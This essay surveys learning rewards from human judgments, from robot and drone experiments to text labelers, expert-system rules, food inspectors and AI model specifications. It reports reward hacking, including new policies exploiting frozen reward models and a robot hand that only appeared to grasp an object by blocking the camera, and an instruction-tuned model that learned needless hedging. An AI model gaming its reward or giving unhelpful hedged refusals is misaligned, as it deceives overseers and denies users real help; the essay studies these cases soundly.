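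People may judge behaviour by regret, which is how far it fell short of the best the robot could have done, rather than by adding up rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that regret predicts people's choices better than total reward does. For example, a clip may show a fast, high rotation that is about to end with the robot on its head. Its total reward so far could be high, but a viewer who sees the fall coming will probably prefer a more modest jump.

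### Judges compared with code

OpenAI also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, about twice as long as the judging took. It produced a flip that the researchers considered much less elegant. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that increases slightly with the robot's height, the effort of its joints and its backward speed. It has no term for landing upright or for elegance.

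Writing such a reward has since become easier. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a sentence about the task and a description of the simulated robot, and GPT-4 wrote the reward code. Hopper then did a backflip in all 100 test runs. GPT-4 may have seen OpenAI's formula, which had been public for six years, but its rewards for other new movements also succeeded at least 94% of the time. The researchers still decided what counted as success by watching videos. When they asked for a four-legged robot, Ant, to lie down, the instruction did not specify which way up, and a person had to see the result before adding that detail.

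For their standard tasks, Christiano and colleagues gave contractors brief written instructions, so the contractors' comparisons partly passed on a written rule. In the Ant task, the contractors were to prefer a robot that was standing upright, then one whose body was higher, and then one that moved faster to the right. The hand-coded reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the robot learned better from the contractors' choices than from choices a program made using that reward.

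Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction about standing upright. The programmer had to turn "upright" into a simple calculation, whereas the contractors could recognise it in any posture the robot got into. But the comparison is between a single run with human judges and an average of five runs with the program.

In the driving game Enduro, contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, which helped a program that would seldom have overtaken one by chance. In Q*bert, where a character jumps between coloured blocks, a program trained on human choices failed to get past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They could judge play that was better than their own, but they first needed some idea of what was happening in the game.

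### Why the judging has to continue

In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. The resulting Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. A program that knew the real score made the comparisons, so human error did not cause this. A player that has just started training loses most points, so the early clips probably contained many examples of losing points and few of scoring them.

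*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that once feedback stops, the policy keeps exploring and the reward model must extrapolate to situations nobody has judged. If it overestimates their reward, the policy learns to seek them out. DAgger addresses a similar problem by asking an expert for the right action in the situations the learner reaches. New comparisons can cover such situations for a reward model, but the person only has to say which attempt is better, and they may be able to do this without knowing the right action.

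A reward model can have this weakness even if it has already produced a good policy. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new players from scratch. Some of the new players learned to exploit the reward models' errors. The reward models had been good enough to guide the first players, whose mistakes people corrected during training, but they did not fully capture what people wanted.

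Fresh comparisons have a similar advantage in training language models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a method that alternates between updating the reward model and the policy. In tests where a simulator made the choices, this did better than training on a fixed set of comparisons. Earlier methods that also used fresh comparisons had collapsed after a number of rounds, so fresh comparisons alone do not keep training stable.

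### One backflip, three ways

Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, taught the Hopper robot to backflip in three separate ways, using a hand-coded reward, comparisons or one video. For the video method, a person watched 0.3-second clips of the robot beside clips from the video and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A neural network learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions served as the reward.

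| Method | Human judgments | Backflips in 8 seconds | Highest score on the hand-coded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded reward | None | 2 | 19,860 |
| Comparisons | 350 | 1 | 2,064 |
| One video and similarity ratings | 350 | 2 | 3,365 |

The scores favour the hand-coded reward, because the researchers scored all three robots with the function that one of them had trained on. They also measure much more than the number of flips. Two of the robots did two flips each, but one scored almost six times as much as the other. The comparison method had only 350 answers, compared with 900 in the original experiment. The video showed the robot that had trained on the hand-coded reward, so someone had to write a rule before there was anything to demonstrate.

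Gandhi and colleagues avoided this dependence in another experiment, using a YouTube video of a person doing a backflip. After 365 ratings, Hopper learned to do one too. A person has arms and two legs, while Hopper has only one leg, so there was no fixed way to match the movements in the video to Hopper's joints. Instead, the rater judged how similar the movements looked, and through those ratings conveyed what would count as a backflip on one leg.

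### A drone that learned to loop

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to teach a small drone the powerloop, a vertical circle that it flies over and over. They also wrote a reward function for the task by hand. It has three terms:

reward = 0.5 × speed around the circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − penalties for jittery commands

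The first term rewards the drone for flying along a target circle, up to a maximum speed. The second keeps the loop in one vertical plane. If the units are metres and seconds, drifting one metre out of the plane cancels the reward for flying at 6 metres per second. The third protects the hardware from rapid changes in the rotation and thrust commands, with weights of only 0.008 and 0.0001.

This is a reasonable description of a loop, but Merk and colleagues point out that people watching acrobatics may also care about smoothness, timing and style. The formula has no term for timing or style, and it penalises jitter in the commands, which is not quite the same as penalising an uneven flight path.

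A single judge watched 1,064 pairs of short animations and gave 1,000 usable answers. Training and judging together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Excluding ties, the flight the judge preferred also scored higher on the written reward in 60.7% of pairs. Chance agreement would be about 50%, so the written reward captured some of what the judge cared about.

The policy trained on the judge's choices learned the loop in simulation and then flew it on a real 220-gram drone. The judge also chose which version of the policy to fly. A policy trained with the same method and settings learned a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward.

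In a separate test, a program used the written reward to answer 1,000 comparisons. A policy trained on those answers with the standard method earned 55.2% as much of that reward as a policy trained on the reward directly. Merk and colleagues' method, which also estimates how uncertain each reward is, earned 88.4%. There were only three runs of each, and the results varied too widely for the difference to be statistically significant.

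Those two percentages measure how well comparisons can recover a written rule, not whether people like the resulting flights. Much of the evidence from robots has the same limit, since most studies save money by using a programmed reward to make the comparisons, as *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes. Such tests can be misleading. When Kim and colleagues replaced a program's choices with people's in a set of walking and hopping tasks, the average score fell from 79.6 to 62.4 with a moment-by-moment reward model but rose slightly, from 80.1 to 83.7, with their own model.

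### When the rule and the judge disagree

Merk and colleagues take the 60.7% as evidence that hand-written rewards miss what people want and that comparisons capture it better. They may well be right, but if the judge had no part in writing the rule, some of the disagreement may only reflect different tastes. An inattentive judge could also have produced that figure.

The formula may have expressed exactly what the judge wanted, and the judge may have made mistakes on 39.3% of the pairs. That error rate seems high, but the drone often got no further than half a flip during training, so many pairs may have shown two similar failures. Showing the judge the same pairs again would help test this explanation. If the judge made mistakes independently at that rate each time, only about 52% of the answers would match. If 90% matched, the error rate would be about 5%, far too low to explain the disagreement.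 Merk and colleagues do not report any measure of their judge's consistency.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a viewer may make the same mistake every time. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that a loop can look better or worse depending on the camera angle. In one OpenAI experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to hold the object. People approved because they could not judge depth. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the picture.

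Viewers also can't see forces or energy use. A drone could fly a beautiful loop while its commands jittered enough to wear out the motors, and the written rule would then correctly give a plainer flight a higher score. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large joint forces from their robot tasks because viewers could not see those forces. This made the comparisons a fairer test of the method, but someone who had to replace worn motors would want the penalties restored.

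In other cases the rule is clearly at fault. Kim and colleagues describe a pair of clips in which a four-legged robot tries to reach a goal in a maze. A program ranked the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal higher, although the robot had flipped over. The person preferred the other clip. We side with the person because we know a robot on its back won't get any further. The count of agreements and disagreements doesn't include that information. One person's choices also can't show whether other people would like the same loops.

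Knowing why the judge preferred each flight would help. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) has people name the respects in which two attempts differ, such as speed, safety or smoothness, and choose the better attempt in each. The reward model then learns a separate score for each respect. If the drone's judge had done this, the answers might have shown that most of the disagreements were about smoothness, and the formula could have included a term for it. But the method wouldn't work for a judge who can see that one loop is better but can't say in what respect.

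## Labelers who rank text: what they add to their instructions

The drone had a single judge, but companies that train language models hire teams of labelers to compare or rate a system's outputs, and write instructions for them to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually full accounts of this work between 2020 and 2022, so we can see where labelers went beyond the instructions and used their own judgment.

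### From instructions to a label

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, a 20-year-old man asks for tips on what he calls his first ever date. He has had a girlfriend for three years, but they never really dated. He and the new woman will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous and excited.

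In his own summary, the man mentions a first date after three years in a relationship and describes himself as "terrified". A model trained on demonstrations wrote that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and is asking what they should bring and do.

Labelers on this project first read both summaries without the post and wrote down what they took each to mean. This step catches ambiguities that are hard to notice once you know the story. The man's summary, for instance, could mean he is dating again after a long relationship. The labelers then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

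The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The researchers added that there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading them off, and that labelers would learn this through practice and feedback. In the example, the labeler still has to decide which summary's fault is worse. The man's summary conveys his feelings but exaggerates them, while the model's is accurate but leaves out his nerves and the fact that this is his first date.

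New labelers practised on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs the researchers immediately gave their own choice and the reasons for it. The researchers kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Afterwards they answered the labelers' questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements and fired the weakest performers. The labelers therefore learned much of the researchers' standard by practising and being corrected, which is how Ryle thought people learn skills.

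The comparisons taught the models something that demonstrations had not. People preferred summaries from a small model trained on comparisons to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger trained only on demonstrations.

### Screening labelers or trusting them

OpenAI screened labelers more formally for InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine answers to each request. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for about 75%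 agreement on each.

Labelers put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data. For the final evaluations, the researchers told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. Labelers could still prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and did not concern something high-stakes, such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. At the end of the instructions, the researchers told them to use their best judgment.

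Anthropic did much less to define its standard. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but told them that lying isn't helpful. Labelers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers selected labelers by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, guessing that such people would also judge well.

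| Project | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Labelers and researchers, on one set of pairs | 77% |
| Summaries | Researchers with each other, on the same set | 73% |
| Summaries | Researchers with each other, after discussing the pairs | about 95% |
| Summaries | Labelers with each other, in the training data | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Screened labelers with each other | 72.6% |
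| InstructGPT | Unscreened labelers with each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic | Labelers and researchers | about 63% |

The tasks differed, so these figures can't show which company had the better labelers. But OpenAI's screening was not necessary for agreement of around 75%, since the unscreened group agreed slightly more often.

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each person independently finds it with probability p. They would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 73% agreement would mean that each is right about 84% of the time, and 63% would mean about 75%. If single labelers agree with researchers 72% of the time, the majority of three labelers should agree with the researchers about 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured 77%. Either independent mistakes or differences in taste could explain these figures.

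The 95% figure is more informative, because talking would not have helped much if the researchers had disagreed over fixed tastes. Some may have given way to a colleague, but the researchers probably often pointed out things the others had missed.

Low agreement does less damage than one might expect, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's reward model chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with an average human score of 75%. Mistakes that labelers share do not cancel out, however. Anthropic's labelers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, because they rarely checked them. The reward model scored a polished but inaccurate account of American elections much higher than a reply that honestly admitted ignorance.

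### Weight, tone and local custom

Labelers add their own judgment of how much each criterion matters, as in the summary of the beach date, and of tone, such as how far "terrified" is from "a bit nervous". Models do not always learn when a criterion applies. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that labelers rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to favor it.

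Labelers also bring the customs of the places they come from. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues point out in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that people who share a value can disagree about what it means, how to act on it and how much it matters. Some people see the sentence "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems" as hate speech, while others see it as an expression of political frustration. The InstructGPT instructions told labelers to mark down text that denigrated members of certain groups, but two people could follow that instruction faithfully and still disagree about this sentence.

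The researchers warned labelers not to assume that "football" meant American football, but they could list only the local assumptions they had noticed. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The labelers couldn't see where customers would use the answers. In Collins's terms, they contribute collective tacit knowledge, but that knowledge belongs to their own communities, and the user's community may not recognise it.

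### Whose judgment a label represents

Whether a developer should correct a labeler who disagrees depends on the labeler's role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Labelers may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may represent the public and therefore have authority to decide how the system should behave.

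Suppose ten labelers read a reply, and seven call it harmful.

| Labelers' role | Meaning of the 7–3 split | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Some labelers have misread the designers' standard | Follow the designers, who may overrule all ten |
| Evidence about a fact | Some labelers are wrong about the harm | Favour the majority or those with expertise |
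| Evidence about a community's views | Perhaps 70% of the community would object | Record the 70% instead of a single verdict |
| Authority | The vote was seven to three | Apply a fair rule, such as majority vote, and accept the result |

If a factual question has two answers that are equally likely at the outset, and each labeler is independently right 60% of the time, a 7–3 majority is about 84% likely to be right. This calculation doesn't apply to a vote, which can be binding even if there is no right answer.

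Coyne puts both OpenAI projects in the first row. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, and a 75% agreement threshold suits that purpose. It would not suit a project meant to give labelers authority, because a group chosen for agreeing with the designers can't represent people who disagree with them. Coyne thinks labelers can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the designers consent to be bound by the labelers' judgments. Neither company met these conditions.

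Coyne classifies Anthropic's labelers as providers of evidence, but objects that the company diluted their judgment by discussing hard cases with them on Slack. This criticism looks weak, because Bai and colleagues describe Slack as a way to hear about pay and other problems.

Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. The designers could settle a chatbot's style, for example, while people with medical knowledge check dosages and a representative group decides how it handles political controversies. This would make clear who is responsible for what. But a labeler who picks the better reply overall also decides how much style matters compared with accuracy. If a different group judges each quality, someone else has to set those weights, and Coyne leaves open how they should be set.

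### Whether labelers have preferences to report

All three roles assume that a label expresses some judgment. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it often doesn't. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes.

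Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a spectrum by how much they reveal about the labeler's values. Non-attitudes reveal nothing. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant, reveal something but can change with the wording. Genuine preferences reveal the most and stay fairly stable over time and across equivalent questions. Labels can also be artifacts, as when a labeler misreads the task.

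A search of two collections of ratings on 100-point scales found labelers who had contradicted themselves. In one collection, a labeler rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In the other collection, a labeler gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

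The researchers classified 44 cases in which the same person gave identical text ratings at least 15 points apart. Of these contradictions, they judged 57% to be non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences, 9% artifacts and 2% genuine but unsettled preferences. They based the classification partly on whether the text offered anything to have a preference about, so it isn't independent evidence that people lack preferences about greetings.

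The more consistent half of the labelers rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the highly inconsistent labelers changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests.

That is a large effect for a seemingly routine data-cleaning decision, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. The scale may partly explain the link between consistency and severity. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, so the filter may favour severe labelers as well as careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues do not settle whether filtering would improve reward models. In the summarization project, dropping labelers who often disagreed with the researchers did not help, and dropping low-confidence labels did harm.

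These were also ratings, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons. A person may have no stable idea of what a 50 means and still reliably choose the better of two replies. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons more consistent than scores for robot clips, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences when the difference in quality is clear. They worry more about questions of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

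Labelers can each be consistent and still judge different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Given two replies to the bereaved woman, the first labeler might always choose the one with details of grief counsellors, and the second the one that asks about her father. Anthropic left "helpful" undefined, which makes such differences more likely, and the labels alone don't show whether two labelers read the word differently or hold different values.

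A labeler's judgment may also change with their state. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that labelers under prolonged strain may come to favour different replies, perhaps ones that offer quick and strong emotional validation. Suppose, for illustration, that rested labelers choose such a reply 50% of the time and strained labelers 70%. If half the labels come from strained labelers, the overall rate will be about 60%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions won't bring it down to 50%.

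This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and there is little about people who rank replies. Stiennon and colleagues checked for drift by repeatedly asking labelers to compare the original posters' summaries with those of a fixed model. The labelers' preference stayed roughly constant, which counts against a large shift in that project, though comparing summaries of Reddit posts is probably less distressing than provoking a chatbot into abuse.

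### Asking labelers for their reasons

Asking labelers to explain their choices may be an unreliable remedy. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered evidence that people are often wrong about what influenced them. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In a 2010 study by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues, shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then explained their choice while sampling what they thought was the same one. The researchers had secretly switched the samples, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the time.

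Giving reasons may also make the judgment itself worse. In 1991, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that expert tasters had ranked from very good to very bad. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people who list reasons focus on what is easy to put into words, even when it has little to do with how much they like the jam.

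That study had only about 50 participants, but later work supports a limited version of the finding. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons worsened people's judgments of how much others would like some advertisements, but improved their estimates of facts such as the length of the Amazon. In 2014, more than 20 laboratories repeated a related experiment by Schooler and found that people who described a bank robber just before looking at a line-up were about 16 percentage points less likely to identify him. This fits Polanyi's observation that we recognise faces without being able to say how.

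None of these experiments involved ranking chatbot replies, but they suggest that the best time to ask for reasons depends on the question. A labeler checking facts or arithmetic should probably write out the reasoning first. A labeler judging tone should choose first and explain afterwards, so that the explanation can't affect that choice. It could still affect later choices, because someone who has written "too formal" fifty times may start looking for formality. Developers could check for this by comparing labelers who explain their choices with labelers who don't.

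Developers should also treat the explanations as guesses to test. If a labeler says they chose a reply because it was shorter, developers can ask them to judge new pairs that differ only in length. The researchers' 95% agreement after discussion shows that exchanging reasons can lead people to agree, but not that it makes their judgments more accurate.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Even a stable preference may reveal little about a person's values, because it leaves out their reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore call preference a thin concept, unlike thick concepts such as honesty and kindness, which both describe and evaluate. If two labelers prefer the same reply, one for its honesty and the other for its kindness, they may still disagree about a kind lie.

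Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to putting every value on one scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither without thinking the two equally good. If the options were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would make them prefer to move, but it might well not. A reward model's scores can represent a tie, but not two options that are neither equal nor ranked.

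Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that labelers usually judge how well a reply follows an instruction, or how well a robot does a task, rather than say what they want from life. In narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, people generally know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, and a single score can represent the result.

Someone who chooses the more helpful reply is applying a thick concept, and many such choices, including some where honesty and kindness conflict, could reveal a good deal about how they understand it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding a system to the standards of its role, such as that of a good assistant, instead of matching preferences. OpenAI's question about which answer one would want from a customer assistant is close to this proposal.

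The reply is convincing for systems with narrow jobs, but weaker for a general assistant that advises the same person on many subjects over several years. Labelers who compare thousands of travel plans show how they weigh time against comfort, but not what the assistant should tell someone wondering whether to leave their country for good.

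## Written rules for experts, inspectors and chatbots

How much a written rule conveys depends a good deal on the reader. OpenAI told its labelers to use their best judgment in applying their instructions, but a simple computer program has no judgment and can apply only what people have written down for it. Food inspectors interpret a rule using years of experience, and language models use what they have learned from human writing.

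### Rules for a program that knows nothing else

Expert systems are programs that give advice by applying stored rules. Their builders usually got the rules by interviewing experts, which took a long time. In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), Michalski and Chilausky compared this method with having a program learn the rules from cases of soybean disease. Plant pathologists described how they make a diagnosis, and the researchers turned their descriptions into rules. The program AQ11 produced a second set of rules from 290 diagnosed cases of 15 diseases.

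*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983), by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, explains how the resulting system works. One description of purple seed stain requires abnormal, purple seeds in September or October. Read strictly, it excludes a plant with purple seeds in August. A farmer would allow for this because August is close to September, but the researchers had to program it in by treating neighbouring months as a slightly weaker match.

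They also had to decide how to weigh the symptoms. The experts' rules separate important signs from signs that support a diagnosis. The system averages how well a plant matches the signs in each group, then counts the important signs for 80% of the score and the supporting ones for 20%. In one example, a plant has mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in August, and the weather has been normal. It shows all the important signs of powdery mildew and one of the two supporting ones, so powdery mildew scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew, which grows on the lower surface, scores 0.79. The system offers both diagnoses, with powdery mildew first. If the mildew had been on the lower surface, powdery mildew would have scored 0.64, just below the cut-off of 0.65, and the system would have dropped it.

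The table shows how the two sets of rules did on 340 test cases.

| Result | Experts' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules nearly always listed the right disease but often ranked another above it. This suggests that the pathologists could say which symptoms point to which disease, and that the errors came from how much each symptom counted. The pathologists were not entirely responsible for those errors, because the researchers had assumed the 80:20 split.

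The comparison also favoured the learned rules in some ways. In *Classification Accuracy*, Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out that AQ11 received prior knowledge from experts as well as examples. Pathologists had diagnosed those examples. The researchers chose the cut-off and part of the scoring method separately for each set of rules, according to what worked best.

Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, later tried and failed to reproduce the results for the experts' rules from the public copy of the data. Bloedorn (1992) passed on her notes in *Soybean data explanation*. She found 144 plants whose stems were recorded as normal although they had fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no, and she suspected that the data differed from the original. She also could not tell from the 1980 paper how to run some parts of the rules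 on a computer. The paper referred readers to another article for the details, but she could not find it.

Ben-David and Mandel ran a cleaner test, in which students each graded about 95 imaginary lecturers based on four qualities, such as teaching method and attitude to students. The students then tried to write rules that would reproduce their own grades. Only 14 of the 39 finished the rules to their own satisfaction. On a scale from 0 to 4, the rules had a mean squared error of 1.269, compared with 0.319 for neural networks trained on 70% of each student's grades and tested on the rest. The networks did better for all 14 students.

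The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so always guessing the average grade would have given an error of about 0.98. The students' rules had a larger error than that. But they were first drafts by people with no particular expertise, whereas the builders of an expert system would have tested and revised such rules for months.

### Two inspectors in the same kitchen

In Seattle, two inspectors watched a restaurant make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite it. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a randomised trial with the health department of Seattle and King County that measured how common such disagreements are. Half of the food inspectors took part in peer review, spending one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored violations separately, then compared results, and they disagreed 60% of the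 time.

In *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (2019), Ho and Elias explain that the 60% figure is the share of inspections in which the two inspectors cited major items of the code differently. It is not the share of items they disagreed about. Suppose there are 20 major items and two inspectors agree on each one 95.5% of the time, independently of the others. They will still disagree about at least one item in 60% of their inspections.

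The inspectors had seen the same conditions, and they sometimes cited different items even when they agreed about the risks, so they disagreed partly about what the code required. This happened even though the federal model food code runs to nearly 800 pages. One inspector said they had thought they knew the code until they compared their assessments with other people's.

The department used the paired visits to find the items that caused the most confusion. Inspectors discussed these every week, and the department wrote guidance on them. Ho then compared more than 28,000 solo inspections by the two groups. Peer review increased the number of violations inspectors detected by 17 to 19%. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so the group also became more consistent. But Ho and Elias say that substantial differences remained.

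The trial is good evidence that discussing cases can help people apply a rule more consistently with one another. It is weaker evidence that they applied the rule more correctly, because there was no answer key. The trial also can't separate the effect of the visits from that of the meetings and the new guidance.

Some of what inspectors learned from each other was easy to put into words. Ho describes Ray Solis, an inspector for 18 years, who asks deli managers to take their meat slicer apart. A slicer can look spotless from outside and still spread salmonella. Colleagues picked up the habit by watching him. In Collins's terms, this was relational tacit knowledge, which had gone unstated only because nobody had thought to pass it on.

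### How a principle becomes conduct

A language model can draw on much more knowledge to interpret a rule than the soybean program could. It was trained on a vast amount of human writing, including many examples of flattery, condescension and tact, so a short principle can refer to conduct that nobody has described in detail. Developers can put the principle in the model's prompt. To change how the model behaves when the principle isn't in the prompt, they usually have a model apply the principle to many cases and then train the model on the results.

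Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) did this in two stages. In the first, a model answered requests that invited harmful replies, criticised its answers against a written principle and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and a reward model learned from those choices. The principles thus became demonstrations in the first stage and pairwise comparisons in the second. People wrote the principles, but a model supplied the examples and judgments, so how it interpreted the principles determined what the training taught.

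OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) taught models to reason about the rules before answering. The researchers gave a model the safety policies and a request, and the model wrote out how the policies applied, then answered. A second model, which also had the policies, picked out the good examples. The researchers then removed the policies from the prompts and trained on the reasoning and answers, so the model learned to recall the relevant policy. They followed this with reinforcement learning, using a grader that had access to the policies.

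*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trained models separately on each of 66 values from a constitution, using 5,000 requests and answers per value, which gives a rough idea of how many examples one value may need. The specification for one of these values, "non-condescending engagement", need not list every condescending phrase, because the model writing the answers has already learned roughly how condescension sounds. If what it learned is slightly wrong, though, the mistake is likely to recur throughout the 5,000 examples.

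### Judgment where instructions run out

Developers have come to rely more openly on the model's judgment. According to Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, the company generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does impose. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions where it thinks predictability matters more than flexibility, such as one on helping people build weapons that could cause mass casualties.

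The constitution argues against narrow rules partly because they can teach a model more than the behavior they specify. Suppose a developer trains a model to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional subject, even when this does not serve the person. Anthropic worries that the model might learn to be the kind of assistant that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. The bereaved woman would get a counsellor's number when she wanted somebody to listen, and the model might become defensive on other subjects.

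OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value and treat their instructions as usually the clearest sign of it. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

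Knowing what a rule is for helps a model extend it sensibly. OpenAI says it is exploring ways to train models on why its principles matter. The experiments on insecure code suggest that a stated purpose can change what a model learns, since training on the same code did much less harm when the users said they needed it for a class. But a user's stated purpose is different from a developer's reason for a rule, and a fair test of reasons has to vary them while keeping the conduct the same.

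Suppose two copies of a model train on identical refusals to reveal a customer's address. One copy also reads that the refusals are meant to protect the customer, and the other that they are meant to protect the company from lawsuits. Researchers could then ask both copies whether to give the address to an ambulance crew that needs it because the customer is in danger. If the copies answer differently, the explanations caused the difference.

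*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) uses a similar design. Midtraining takes place between a model's first training on general text and its training as an assistant. Researchers midtrain one copy of a model on artificial documents meant to influence it in one way and another copy on documents meant to influence it in a different way, while a third copy serves as a control. They then train all three on the same episodes, using imitation in one version of the experiment and reinforcement learning in another. Because the later training is the same, a consistent difference in conduct afterwards can be attributed to the documents.

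### Stress-testing a specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where such documents fail to guide models. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests that set two of the values against each other. In one request, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph, with no caveats, promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs.

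Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec in force at the time. Three models from different companies judged the answers by majority vote. In the table, a model fails if the judges found its answer non-compliant or could not tell.

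| Requests (1,000 of each) | All five models comply | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative. If the rules are clear and five models give very different answers, at least one should happen to comply. When all five fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the document. In a finer breakdown, all five failed in 9.7% of the cases with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least.

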